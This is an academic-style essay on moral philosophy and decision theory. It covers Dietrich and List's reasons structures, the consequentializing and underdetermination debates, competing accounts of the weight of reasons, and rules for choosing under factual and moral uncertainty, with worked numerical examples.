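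If no new properties can be introduced, some theories have to be pluralistic. Dietrich and List's example is the choice among Terminal, Considerable and Slight, where total welfare and disrespect were both relevant. They are right about this example, but only because their structure requires Considerable when all three options are available. A cyclic weighing of total welfare alone matches the pairwise choices but cannot select Considerable from all three. Someone who makes only the three pairwise judgements can therefore be a monist with a cyclic weighing or a pluralist with a transitive one.

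Atomism is easier to obtain than Dietrich and List's discussion suggests. In Dancy's example, L was "breaks the law" and J was "the law in question is intrusive". If these are the only admissible properties, every representation must include ∅ ▷ {L} and {L, J} ▷ {J}, which violates separability. If O, "the law in question is not intrusive", is also admissible and relevant, the comparison for ordinary laws becomes {O} ▷ {L, O}, and the comparison for intrusive laws remains {L, J} ▷ {J}. Adding the same properties to both sides of one comparison never produces the other, because no option has both O and J. The structure is therefore atomistic and gives the same verdicts. Anyone who admits a property can hardly object that its negation is gerrymandered, so this seems to be a weakness in the definition of atomism rather than a reply to Dancy.

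### Satisficing with option properties alone

A teleological structure needs a transitive weighing relation in which every set ties with itself. If a theory has no dilemmas, Dietrich and List can add these ties without changing its verdicts. They first reduce the relation to the comparisons that the verdicts require, then add a tie between each set and itself.

Transitivity is harder to guarantee. Dietrich and List give a counterexample, a theory of three options in which one option is impermissible whenever a particular other is available. No transitive ranking fits this theory, and if each option has only a single property of its own, the weighing relation must be intransitive too.

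The example looks artificial, but satisficing utilitarianism has exactly the same pattern. The calculation is not in Dietrich and List's paper. Let total-welfare properties be the only relevant ones in every context, and write {w} for {total welfare is w}. For positive totals, let

{w} ⊵ {v} if and only if w ≥ 0.8v

The official's policies A, B and C, with totals of 20, 18 and 15, then compare as follows:

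- 18 is more than 0.8 × 20 = 16, so {20} ≡ {18}.
- 15 is more than 0.8 × 18 = 14.4, so {18} ≡ {15}.
- 15 is less than 0.8 × 20 = 16, so {20} ▷ {15}.

| Available policies | Permissible |
|---|---|
| A and B | A and B |
| B and C | B and C |
| A and C | A |
| A, B and C | A and B |

As in the abstract example, C is wrong whenever A is available, and every policy is otherwise permissible. No transitive relation can yield these verdicts if total welfare is the only property we count as relevant. The choice between B and C requires {15} ⊵ {18}, and the choice between A and B requires {18} ⊵ {20}. Transitivity would then give {15} ⊵ {20}, which would make C permissible in a choice between A and C.

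This structure is the exception to Dietrich and List's claim that satisficing needs context-related properties. Their condition about contrived relativism does not exclude the structure, because it is not relativist.

The representation has to include the comparison with the best alternative somewhere. We can put it into what matters, using the relational property "good enough" and a transitive weighing, or into how things matter, using total welfare as the relevant property and an intransitive weighing. The two versions explain the verdicts slightly differently. In the first, amounts of welfare matter only in determining whether an option is good enough. In the second, the amounts themselves matter, but small differences between them do not count.

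Dietrich and List say they are unsure whether many plausible theories require an intransitive weighing relation. Satisficing, at least, requires one if total welfare is the only admissible property, but not if "good enough" is also admissible.

### Whether the explanations matter

Some philosophers think that if two theories agree about every act, little is left to argue about. Dreier defends this view with what he calls the Extensionality Thesis, that only a moral view's verdicts matter. According to Baumann's *Going Algorithmic*, Dreier suspects that our idea of a good outcome has almost no content apart from its role in guiding choice. If so, to call an outcome better is to say little more than that we should choose it. A consequentialist who claims that the right act has the best outcome then adds nothing to the verdict, and disagrees only in wording with a non-consequentialist who reaches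 the same verdict.

Portmore replies that moral theories are "in the business of specifying what makes acts right". A Kantian and a consequentialist who agree that a lie is wrong may still disagree about why. Dietrich and List agree with Portmore, at least for anyone who thinks moral reasons are important.

A subtler argument for Dreier's side starts from the requirement that equivalent theories agree about all possible acts, including those nobody ever performs. If acts that treat people as ends in themselves are necessarily the acts with the best outcomes, perhaps the two descriptions pick out a single property. Baumann answers that explanation has a direction, which necessary agreement lacks. The Kantian says the act is right because it treats someone as an end, and the consequentialist says it is right because of its outcome. Dreier can respond by recasting the explanation in consequentialist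 terms too, so that an act that shows disrespect is wrong because having shown disrespect is one of its bad consequences.

This response does not handle one of Schroeder's examples well. Frances Kamm bases constraints on the inviolability of persons, a moral status that rules out treating them in certain ways. We can violate a person, but nothing we do can change whether the person has this status. A consequentialist counterpart can count violations as bad outcomes, but doing so does not explain the constraint by a status that no outcome affects.

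Schroeder also points out that Portmore and Dreier, though both consequentializers, cannot both be right. Portmore recommends consequentialism because he finds it compelling that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome. If "best" only means "most worth choosing", as Dreier suggests, this idea is a tautology and cannot make one theory more attractive than another.

Dietrich and List's format can record the sort of difference Portmore has in mind. They treat properties as basic objects that pick out sets of option-context pairs, so two distinct properties may pick out the same set. A Kantian's structure and a consequentialist's can therefore have different relevant properties even if they necessarily give the same verdicts. But two structures can also differ where there is no real disagreement. An egoist who says "Ann's welfare matters when Ann is choosing, and Bob's when Bob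 is" hardly disagrees with one who says "the agent's welfare always matters". Baumann notes that Dietrich and List say relatively little about why the explanations in different structures are incompatible. The two egoists' explanations do not seem incompatible, so Dreier's view is plausible for some pairs of structures even if it is false in general.

### Kantian utilitarians and manufactured theories

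Some philosophers conclude from consequentializing that everyone is really a consequentialist. Brown objects that this is like hiring someone to paint your red house blue and having them build a blue replica next door, which leaves your own house red. He thinks that if consequentialism could match every theory's verdicts, it would become empty as a general doctrine, though each particular version would still give definite verdicts.

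The procedure also works in reverse, which is a difficulty for both conclusions. Portmore describes how to "Kantianize" utilitarianism. We keep its verdicts, but claim that people treat humanity as an end in itself exactly when they give equal consideration to everyone's interests in maximizing total utility. If matching verdicts made every Kantian a consequentialist, they would also make every utilitarian a Kantian. Baumann calls the general project "deontologizing". Its crudest version, which Benjamin Sachs suggested, is a list with one command for each verdict. To make this more like a theory, Baumann proposes adding general duties that can outweigh one another, as in W. D. Ross's ethics, and a principle that explains why the resulting acts are right.

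Dreier doesn't object to deontologizing, since he thinks the theories differ only in notation. Baumann thinks this claim is harder to believe about deontologizing than about consequentializing. A consequentializer broadens the notion of a consequence so that a broken promise counts as one, so a non-consequentialist might accept the result as a restatement of their own theory. But Kantianized utilitarianism and ordinary utilitarianism both explain rightness in traditional ways, and philosophers have long understood those explanations as rivals.

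Some philosophers still distrust theories made by recipe. Nozick called an early form of consequentializing "gimmicky", and Hurley complained that the ranking of outcomes can become an "explanatory fifth wheel", because the consequentializer copies it from another theory's verdicts. In *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, Baumann compares these complaints with a debate in the philosophy of science. André Kukla's recipe for producing a rival to any scientific theory is to suppose that the theory holds only while somebody is observing, and that the universe follows other laws when nobody is. Critics called such rivals parasitic because they depend on the original theory for all their predictions.

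Baumann thinks the moral counterparts fare better, because someone could arrive at a consequentialized theory independently, by adjusting their judgements about right acts and good outcomes until the two fit together. This defence helps some of Dietrich and List's alternative representations more than others. It is hard to imagine anyone arriving at "there is 1 death and the chooser kills someone" as a single basic consideration without first thinking that deaths and killing both matter, but a person could sincerely begin from either of the two structures for satisficing.

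### Parfit's mountain and Quine's problem

A less contrived example of agreement comes from Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011), whose argument is reconstructed in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination* (Baumann 2018). Parfit looks for the best versions of Kantianism, consequentialism and contractualism. He argues that the principles everyone could rationally will (the Kantian test) are the ones whose universal acceptance would make things go best (the consequentialist test). They are very probably also the only principles that nobody could reasonably reject (the contractualist test). He concludes that Kantians, consequentialists and contractualists are "climbing the same mountain on different sides".

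Parfit's argument relies on the disputed premise that everyone has reason to want the impartially best outcomes, and that other considerations do not decisively outweigh this reason. Critics from all three traditions have objected that he misrepresents their view. Parfit defends rule consequentialism, which assesses principles rather than single acts. He rejected consequentializing because it abandons the ordinary meaning of "good".

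Parfit wanted convergence to defend moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true. If the best theories disagree about what is right, we have reason to doubt there is any moral truth to find. Baumann grants the convergence for the sake of argument but replies that it removes only the disagreement about verdicts. Kantians still say that acts are right because everyone could will the principles behind them, and consequentialists that acts are right because of their outcomes.

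Dietrich and List compare this situation to a problem that W. V. Quine raised about science. Two theories may fit all possible observations equally well but explain them differently. Instrumentalists, who regard theories as tools for accommodating observations, think the choice between them matters little. Scientific realists think that at most one of the explanations is true. Here verdicts correspond to observations, and reasons correspond to the unobserved things that a scientific theory describes, so Dreier is the counterpart of an instrumentalist.

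Decision theory has a similar division. *A formal framework for deliberated judgment* (2018) contrasts the reasons people give for their own acts with an outsider's description of those acts in terms of beliefs and preferences. It credits Dietrich and List with trying to close the gap between the two approaches, but finds the gap remains large.

The comparison with science is imperfect, because it assumes that philosophers can identify a theory's verdicts before they consider its explanations. If Hurley is right that some of Kant's and Aristotle's verdicts depend on the agent's reasons, as in the case of the gangster who pays for his coffee, a theory that ignores those reasons does not have the same deontic content as theirs. The contrast between that theory and theirs is then not an example of underdetermination.

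Baumann, who thought of the analogy independently, credits Dietrich and List with the first explicit mention of it and has since used it against moral realism. In a 2022 paper, he presents underdetermination as a sceptical challenge. If several theories agree on all the correct verdicts but give incompatible explanations, we cannot tell from the verdicts which explanation is true. In *Skeptical Repercussions* he treats this as a problem about moral knowledge rather than about the meaning of moral claims. The challenge is more direct for a realist like Parfit, who thinks we can discover moral truths, than for someone who holds only that such truths exist. It would leave much of everyday morality unaffected, since a person can know that a lie is wrong without knowing which theory correctly explains why.

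## Selecting a representation and applying it to new cases

Reasons structures that agree on every case judged so far can differ on the next one, so we have to choose between them before applying one to new cases. Dietrich and List discuss how to choose in their 2016 paper, which aims to explain and predict what a person does. They consider whether a property makes a difference to choices, what evidence other than choices suggests, and how parsimonious the structure is. All three criteria also apply to moral theories, though not with the same force.

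### Evidence for one representation over another

Dietrich and List want a property to count as relevant, as far as possible, only if it makes an observable difference to what someone chooses. Their test starts with a person who is willing to choose an option with one set of properties when the only alternative has another set. We then add a single property to one of the sets, or remove one, and change nothing else. If the person is no longer willing to choose that option, the property matters to them in contexts of that kind. The context properties have to stay fixed throughout, because choosing moisturiser over sunscreen on a cloudy day is no evidence of whether someone cares about UV protection on a sunny one.

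Moral philosophers do much the same when they compare two cases that differ in one respect. If a theory permits either of two acts that produce equal welfare, but forbids one of them once it involves a broken promise, then promise-breaking matters in that theory. The cases can be invented, so we don't have to wait for anyone to face the choice. But the test works badly for quantities such as total welfare, because it requires us to remove a property and keep the rest, and every policy has some total amount of welfare. Dietrich and List offer their definition only for collections of contexts in which this kind of removal is always possible. For quantities, the natural fix is to replace one total with another.

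Besides choices, the evidence includes what people say about their reasons and how their brains respond to particular properties. Dietrich and List suggest that people may know what they care about in a situation better than they know what caused them to care about it. Weak-willed William could probably say that he took the banana for its size, but he might not realize that the smell of chocolate had made him forget to be polite.

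The rationale that defenders of a moral theory give for it is the counterpart of a person's verbal report, but it deserves more weight. A person can be wrong about their own psychology, so other evidence can overrule what they say, whereas a theory has no hidden psychology for its defenders to be wrong about. If Kantians hold that a lie is wrong because it fails to treat someone as an end, then a structure in which only outcomes matter represents a different theory, even if it gives the same verdicts. But if we are studying one person's moral judgements rather than a theory, what the person says is only fallible evidence.

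A parsimonious representation has few relevant properties, changes them little between contexts, and uses a weighing relation that compares few sets. These aims can conflict. With the official's special duties in emergencies, for example, we can keep the relevant properties few by letting them change, or keep them constant by making all of them relevant all the time. Dietrich and List note that a large, constant set may be psychologically implausible for a person. This is not a reason to doubt a representation of a moral theory, because a theory may be as complicated as its defenders like. Shortening W. D. Ross's theory would make it worse if it meant leaving out a duty. I would use parsimony only to choose between representations that the stated rationale supports equally well.

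### Extending a structure to new contexts

Classical choice theory offers little help with new options, because a ranking of old options does not include them. But new options can have the same properties as old ones, and Dietrich and List use this to define three methods of prediction. Each method starts from a structure that explains the choices observed so far.

- The cautious method applies to a new context only if it offers exactly the same sets of admissible properties as some observed context. The prediction is that the person will choose the same sets again.
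- The semi-courageous method ignores irrelevant properties. The new context must have the same context properties as some observed context, which settles what is relevant. The sets of relevant properties on offer must also match those in some observed context, possibly a different one.
- The courageous method also ignores context properties that have never affected what is relevant. The new context has to match an observed one only in those that have.

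William and Polite Pauline can illustrate all three. Pauline puts politeness before size whether or not there is chocolate. Suppose we have seen them choose only from baskets without chocolate, including one with two small red apples and a big banana. Both took an apple, and we explain this by size and politeness. Redness is on the list of admissible properties but is not relevant.

If plums of the same size and colour replace the apples, the cautious method predicts that each will take a plum. If the apples are green, the sets of admissible properties have changed, so we need the semi-courageous method to predict the choice of an apple. If two small chocolate-covered pears replace the apples, only the courageous method yields a prediction, which is that both will politely take a pear. This prediction is right for Pauline but wrong for William, who takes the banana.

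Dietrich and List prove when each method is accurate. Cautious predictions are correct if some reasons structure explains all the person's choices, including those not yet observed. Semi-courageous predictions are correct if we can extend the structure we started with to explain the new choices too. Courageous predictions are correct if we can do this without adding a context property that changes what is relevant. William's case fails this last condition because chocolate changes what he cares about, and we had never seen him near any.

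To apply these conditions to a moral case, suppose someone has told us that the official should choose B = (6, 6, 6) over A = (12, 4, 4) on ordinary days and A over B in emergencies. None of the people affected in these cases lived abroad. The admissible properties are total welfare, the lowest individual level, "there is an emergency" and "the people affected live abroad". We adopt the structure in which total welfare is relevant in emergencies and the lowest level is relevant at other times.

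On an ordinary day, the official should choose B over (4, 12, 4) under the cautious method, since (4, 12, 4) differs from A only in who has which welfare level. Suppose A is replaced by (22, 4, 4), whose total is 30. The semi-courageous method still favours B, because only the lowest levels are relevant and these are still 4 and 6. But someone could accept both original verdicts and reject this one, if they would let the lowest level fall from 6 to 4 for twelve extra units of total welfare but not for two. If totals had also been relevant on ordinary days, the method would have given no verdict, since no earlier case had a total of 30. The choice between two structures that give the same verdicts therefore affects how far we can extend those verdicts to new cases.

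If the people affected live abroad, we need the courageous method, which again favours B over A on an ordinary day. This result is correct only if distance makes no difference to what matters, and many people think that officials owe more to their compatriots. The corresponding assumption in the fruit example was about a man's appetite, but this one is a moral claim that anyone applying the method has to be prepared to defend.

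If a theory's principles settle a new case, a moral prediction is correct when it matches what they imply. If neither the principles nor anyone's considered judgement settles the case, there may be no correct answer to predict, and extending the theory to that case is a proposal about how to develop the theory.

For a fully stated theory, all three methods predict too little. Even the courageous method requires the same relevant sets to have been available together before, yet a utilitarian can compare totals of 37 and 52 without having seen either before. Dietrich and List mention a more general method that needs only a set on the new menu that outweighs or ties with all the others. The methods are most useful when we have scattered verdicts and no principle. Dietrich and List warn that predictions from a few unrepresentative contexts are unreliable. Someone who has never seen a person choose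 among luxury goods cannot know whether luxury changes what the person cares about. Philosophers' examples are unrepresentative in this way because philosophers tend to pick cases for their difficulty.

### How much of Schwarz's objection survives

Schwarz objected that nothing in the model tells us whether to explain your choice of coffee over tea by its taste or by its red cup. New cases separate the two explanations:

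| Drinks on offer | If taste matters | If cup colour matters |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee in red, tea in blue | coffee | coffee |
| Coffee in blue, tea in red | coffee | tea |
| Coffee in red, coffee in blue | either | the red cup |

This is the difference-making test again, and it answers the example as it stands.

The reply doesn't work for properties that always apply to the same things. Dietrich and List mention "80% fat-free" and "20% fat", which are true of exactly the same foods but may affect shoppers differently. The same problem arises in ethics if the acts that treat people as ends are necessarily the acts with the best outcomes. We then couldn't tell from any pair of cases which property matters, and would have to rely on the theory's stated rationale.

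A property can also affect choices without being anyone's reason. Suppose a diner always takes the cup on the left out of habit. The test would count "on the left" as relevant, although the diner would never offer it as a reason. Dietrich and List explain some odd choices by shifts in what a person attends to, but Schwarz also finds it unclear what attention has to do with selecting properties if the selected properties are by definition the person's reasons. So we can use the test to help find the properties that verdicts or choices depend on, but not to determine what makes a property a reason. That part of the objection still stands, though it matters less for a theory whose defenders have stated their reasons.

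Schwarz's example of rain as a reason to carry an umbrella shows a different limit. The test cannot count rain as relevant, because that would mean adding rain to only one of two options that share it. Schwarz views the example the same way and concludes from it that reasons have two roles. Some are part of a system of values, such as your concern to stay warm. Others indicate that an act would promote those values, as rain does for carrying an umbrella, or as a long meeting might for buying coffee. A reasons structure covers only the first role, so we need probabilities to model the second.

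### Reasons that change expected value

Sher (2018), in *Comparative Value and the Weight of Reasons*, set out to connect the weighing of reasons with the maximization of expected value. As Schwarz explains in *Sher on the weight of reasons*, the guiding idea is that a reason's weight is the amount by which learning it would change an act's desirability. A simple version of this fails. Learning that you will win the lottery raises the expected value of getting a coffee, since you would then be drinking coffee as a rich person, but it is no reason to get one. Sher therefore always compares two acts. For acts A and B, let EV(A vs B) be the expected difference between their values. The weight of a reason r for A rather than B is then

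w(r, A vs B) = EV(A vs B given r) − EV(A vs B)

The lottery win raises the value of fetching coffee and of staying at your desk equally, so its weight is zero.

To see how this works for the umbrella, suppose carrying one is better than not carrying one by 10 in the rain and worse by 2 when it is dry. If the probability of rain is 0.2, the expected difference is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.4. Given that it is raining, the difference is 10, so rain has a weight of 9.6. If the probability of rain was already 0.9, the expected difference is 8.8 and the weight of rain is only 1.2. (The numbers are not Sher's.)

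Schwarz objects to this dependence on probability because nothing we are confident of could then be a strong reason. Sher replies that the probabilities are "deliberative" ones, but then the probability that murder is wrong has to be close to zero for the wrongness of murder to be a strong reason against it. Schwarz finds this bizarre, and I agree. Sher's reply also leaves the probabilities without an independent meaning, which makes it hard to apply his theorem that the weights of two reasons add up when neither affects the weight of the other.

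Sher's account and the reasons structure have opposite strengths. On Sher's account, a fact that an act entails cannot be a reason for or against it, because learning that fact would add nothing. The fact that an act is a murder would therefore not be a reason against it. In a reasons structure, properties such as being a murder are the most typical reasons, but facts like the rain are not among the reasons.

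### Reasons as ranked rules

John Horty's approach treats a reason as a default rule, which supports a conclusion unless something defeats it. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), a paper on artificial moral agents, gives the simplest version, which has facts, rules of the form X → Y, and a fixed priority order over the rules. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend at a café and then see a child in danger. The rules are "promised → go to the café" and "child in danger → rescue", and the second has priority. The facts trigger both rules, but you cannot follow both, so the second defeats the first and you ought to rescue the child. If neither rule had priority, there would be two acceptable sets of rules, one for each act. We would then have to decide whether an "ought" needs support from all the acceptable sets or only from one.

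Horty ranks single rules, while Dietrich and List rank sets of properties, which matters when several considerations combine. A favour might outweigh either of two promises alone but be outweighed by both together. Dietrich and List's weighing relation can record this directly, but the fixed-priority version of Horty's theory needs a further rule for the case in which you have made both promises.

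An advantage of Horty's more advanced version is that it can represent why priorities change. According to *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), reasons themselves can set the order of priority, which then depends on the context. For example, a theory could include a rule that welfare takes priority over entitlements in an emergency. That rule would itself be a reason, and other reasons could compete with it. A relevance function can also make welfare matter in emergencies, but it does not treat the emergency as a reason for the change.

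The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* describes "disablers", which stop something from being a reason at all. For example, coercion may mean that a promise gives you no reason to keep it. The relevance function can't always represent this by dropping promises when there is coercion, because it selects properties for a whole menu of options. If you have promised your evening to two people, and only one of them forced you to, "keeps a promise" is relevant to both options or to neither. We have to use a property such as "keeps a freely made promise" instead, which turns the absence of coercion from a background condition into part of the reason.

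There may also be "exclusionary" reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who promises to consider only what is best for their daughter when spending a bonus. The enjoyment they would get from an espresso machine is still a reason to buy one, but the promise rules out acting on it. A reasons structure can give the right verdict by making the enjoyment irrelevant, but it then represents an excluded reason in the same way as a reason that no longer exists. Some philosophers doubt that there are exclusionary reasons, but those who accept them would find this representation inaccurate.

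### Requiring and justifying

The rival accounts that most challenge a single weighing relation give each reason two weights. Suppose you can save a child from a burning building only by suffering severe burns. Most people think you may either stand by or attempt the rescue, but that the rescue is morally better.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a standard principle is that an option is permissible if the reasons for it are not outweighed by the reasons for any alternative. This is the never-outweighed rule. If the reasons for running into a fire to save a child are weightier than the reasons for standing by, the rule forbids standing by. If they are equally weighty, a small additional reason for the rescue should break the tie and make the rescue required. Yet if the child is holding a small dog that you would also save, you still don't have to run into the fire.

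Ruth Chang answers that reasons can be "on a par", a looser relation than equality that normally still holds when one of them is slightly improved. Leaving the two sets of properties unranked has the same effect on the verdicts. But Tucker argues in *Parity, moral options, and the weights of reasons* that parity solves only one of two paradoxes for accounts with a single weight, and that it cannot replace a second weight. In the fire case, parity explains why both options are permissible but not how the rescue can be better, since neither of two options on a par is better than the other.

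Joshua Gert proposed separating a reason's justifying weight, its power to make an act permissible, from its requiring weight, its power to make a permissible act required. Douglas Portmore and others have developed the idea, and Tucker (2025), in *The weight of reasons*, builds a "Dual Scale" model of ethics on it. On this view, an option is permissible if its justifying weight is at least as great as the requiring weight of every alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses these numbers for the fire:

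| Option | Justifying weight | Requiring weight |
|---|---|---|
| Stand by and avoid the burns | 500 | 5 |
| Rescue the child | 100 | 100 |

Standing by is permissible because 500 is more than 100, and the rescue is permissible because 100 is more than 5. Daniel Muñoz adds that one option is better than another if it has more requiring weight, so the rescue is better.

One weighing relation can reproduce the verdicts about permissibility, though this construction is not in Dietrich and List's papers. Let S ⊵ S′ mean that the justifying weight of S is at least the requiring weight of S′. If no option has more requiring than justifying weight, the outweigh-all rule permits exactly the options that are permissible under the two weights. In the fire case, standing by ties with the rescue. If saving the dog as well raises both weights of the rescue to 110, standing by also ties with the improved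 rescue, even though the improved rescue strictly outweighs the original. The relation is therefore intransitive, which Dietrich and List allow.

A single relation cannot express that the rescue is better but standing by is still permissible. If we record the two as tied, we omit that the rescue is better. If we let the rescue strictly outweigh standing by, standing by becomes wrong when these are the only two options, whichever of Dietrich and List's three rules we use. Using other relevant properties would not help, because the same relation would still have to determine both which option is better and which options are permissible.

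Frances Kamm's version of the case adds the promise to meet a friend at the café. You may stand by rather than suffer the burns, but not if you could keep your promise instead. This is puzzling if each reason has one fixed weight. Avoiding the burns must weigh at least as much as the child's life, and the child's life outweighs the promise, yet the promise makes it wrong to stand by. Some philosophers conclude that a reason's weight can depend on the alternative, but sets of properties offer a simpler explanation. Standing by has the set {no burns} and going to the café has {no burns, promise kept}, so going to the café strictly outweighs standing by. If both are unranked against {child saved}, the never-outweighed rule permits rescuing the child or going to the café, but not standing by. The weight of avoiding burns doesn't have to change, because you avoid them whether you stand by or go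 to the café.

Not everyone accepts two weights. Sergio Tenenbaum worries that they would let people switch between options arbitrarily, and Berker argues in *A Reason Itself Neither Requires nor Permits* that the distinction is not legitimate. But the belief that some permissible acts are better than others is much more widespread than any theory of weights, and a faithful representation of common-sense morality has to include it. Dietrich and List's extra function for acts beyond the call of duty can record which acts a saint would choose, but it only lists them. To explain why the rescue is better, we would need a second weighing relation that ranks options by moral merit, while the first determines which are permissible.

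## Rules for choosing under uncertainty about facts and about morality

The official chose among policies A, B and C, whose results were certain. To cover choices with uncertain results, Dietrich and List change only what counts as an option. The relevance function and the weighing relation work as before.

### Uncertainty about facts

One approach treats each option as a lottery, a probability distribution over outcomes such as welfare levels. A lottery has properties, just as any other option does. For a theory on which we should maximize expected welfare (the average of the welfare levels, weighted by their probabilities), the relevant properties have the form "the expected welfare is w", and higher values of w outweigh lower ones. A more cautious rule, maximin, selects the lottery with the best worst case. Its relevant properties have the form "the lowest welfare level with a non-zero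 probability is w".

The other approach, from Leonard Savage, needs no probabilities. It treats an option as an act with a definite outcome in each possible state of the world. Dietrich and List give the example of a flood barrier, which costs 100 whether or not there is a flood. Without the barrier, a flood causes a loss of 1,000, and nothing is lost if there is no flood.

| Act | Payoff if no flood | Payoff if flood | Best case | Largest regret |
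|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the barrier | −100 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| Do not build it | 0 | −1,000 | 0 | 900 |

The maximax rule selects the act with the highest possible payoff, which is not building. Its relevant properties have the form "the best possible payoff is x". The minimax regret rule selects building. An act's regret in a state is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in that state. Building the barrier has a regret of 100 if there is no flood, and not building has a regret of 900 if there is one. The relevant properties have the form "the regret in state s is r", so each act has one for every state. One act's set of properties outweighs another's if its largest regret is smaller.

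An act's best-case payoff is an option property, but its regret is relational because it depends on what else the agent could have done. Suppose the town in Dietrich and List's example could also build a marina that would earn 850 if there is no flood and lose 2,000 if there is. The largest regrets would then be 950 for the barrier, 900 for building nothing and 1,900 for the marina. Adding the marina therefore switches the choice under minimax regret from the barrier to building nothing, even though the marina itself is not chosen.

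If we know the probability of a flood, the acts become lotteries. Not building has an expected payoff of −1,000 times that probability, so maximizing the expected payoff favours the barrier when the probability is above 0.1. Maximin favours the barrier whenever a flood is possible. Dietrich and List call properties like maximin's "modal", because they depend only on what can happen, and call properties like expected welfare "probabilistic".

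All of this concerns uncertainty about facts. Someone who applies minimax regret may not know whether the river will flood, but is sure that regret is what matters.

### Four rules for moral uncertainty

People can also be unsure what matters. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) imagine that Alice has £20, which could buy either a pleasant restaurant meal or bed nets that protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts about both options, but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. Her uncertainty is moral because no further fact about malaria or bed nets would remove it.

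MacAskill and colleagues call an option "appropriate" if a rational and morally conscientious person with the same beliefs would not prefer any available alternative. They need a separate word because an appropriate option can be wrong according to every theory the person takes seriously. In their example, a doctor, Susan, has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, a woman named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. Susan is sure that she should maximize total welfare, but thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to count fully or not at all.

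| Susan's options | Value if Charlotte's welfare does not count | Value if it counts fully | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dose to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the dose | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| Whole dose to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the dose is slightly wrong on either view. But each of the other options has an even chance of being gravely wrong, so splitting seems the sensible choice.

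The simplest rule, My Favourite Theory, is to follow the theory in which one has most credence. Edward Gracely proposed it in 1996, and Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defend a refined version, in which one turns to less credible theories when the favourite permits everything. The rule's main difficulty is determining what counts as a single theory. MacAskill and colleagues describe someone with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a non-consequentialist theory, who then notices that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different forms and gives each 0.3. The non-consequentialist theory is now her favourite, although nothing important has changed.

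Gustafsson and Torpman reply that two theories count as one if you are certain you will never face a case where they give different verdicts. This makes the count less arbitrary, but it divides people's credence very finely. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.02 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in each of 98 theories that give slightly different amounts of priority to the worse off. She must then follow utilitarianism even when the other 98 theories all forbid what it recommends.

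My Favourite Option avoids this problem by choosing the option most likely to be permissible. Ted Lockhart suggested this rule but then rejected it. Like My Favourite Theory, it ignores how wrong an act would be, so neither rule ever lets Susan split the dose.

A third rule, maximizing expected choiceworthiness, does recommend splitting. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, and its expected choiceworthiness is the average of these values across theories, weighted by credence in each theory. In *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*, Podgorski lists Lockhart, Jacob Ross, and MacAskill and Ord among the defenders of some form of this rule. MacAskill and colleagues adopt it as their default because expected value is the standard way to handle uncertainty about facts, and they see no reason to treat moral uncertainty differently.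 They imagine someone who is sure that it is wrong to eat persons but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. They argue that it would be bizarre if she had to find out which before deciding what to eat.

One objection is that this rule gives demanding theories too much influence. Peter Singer has argued that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the very poor. Almost everyone agrees that giving is at least permissible, so even a tiny credence in Singer's conclusion might seem to make keeping the money inappropriate. MacAskill and colleagues answer that someone who doubts Singer may also think they have more reason to spend the money on themselves or their family. If wrongly keeping the money is ten times as serious as needlessly giving it away, giving is appropriate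 only for people whose credence in Singer's conclusion is at least about 0.1.

We cannot calculate expected choiceworthiness for theories that only rank options. Kant's ethics may be one, since it ranks murder as worse than lying without any measure of how much worse. For such theories, MacAskill and colleagues recommend a voting method, the Borda rule. Under each theory, an option gains one point for each available option ranked below it and loses one for each ranked above it. We multiply each score by our credence in that theory, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total.

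In one example, a judge is trying a defendant who is almost certainly innocent, but a crowd will riot if he is acquitted. The judge has a credence of 0.35 in a theory that ranks a guilty verdict first, a retrial second and an acquittal last. She has a credence of 0.34 in a theory that ranks a retrial first, an acquittal second and a guilty verdict last, and 0.31 in one that ranks an acquittal first, a retrial second and a guilty verdict last. My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option both recommend the guilty verdict, although the theories that rank it last have a combined credence of 0.65. The Borda rule recommends a retrial, which scores 0.68, compared with −0.08 for an acquittal and −0.60 for a guilty verdict.

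### Whether moral uncertainty should matter

Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson, Brian Hedden and Elizabeth Harman, think that only uncertainty about facts affects what people ought to do. Robinson calls them "Excluders" in *Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant If Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?*. On their view, if Charlotte's welfare counts fully, Susan ought to give her the whole dose, whatever moral doubts Susan has.

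Weatherson's main complaint, as Podgorski reports it, is that rules for moral uncertainty encourage a kind of fetishism, because a good person cares about happiness and suffering rather than rightness as such. Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but protects him out of friendship, and many readers admire him for it. Harman argues that ignorance of facts can excuse a wrong act but moral ignorance cannot. According to Robinson, Hedden suggests that this may be because moral truths can be known a priori, by reflection alone. Hedden also doubts that anyone will find a coherent rule for moral uncertainty.

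MacAskill and colleagues reply that a good person can care both about suffering and about not acting wrongly. Someone who cared only about suffering would have no motive to change when they discovered that something else mattered. The charge of fetishism seems especially weak in Susan's case, because she could split the dose out of concern for both patients, without thinking about rightness.

Another worry is a regress, since a person may be unsure which rule for moral uncertainty is correct, then unsure how to handle that uncertainty, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues accept that higher levels of uncertainty may need their own rules, but they doubt that any human is uncertain at every level. They add that anyone who believes in rational choice faces the same problem, because people can also doubt what makes a choice rational.

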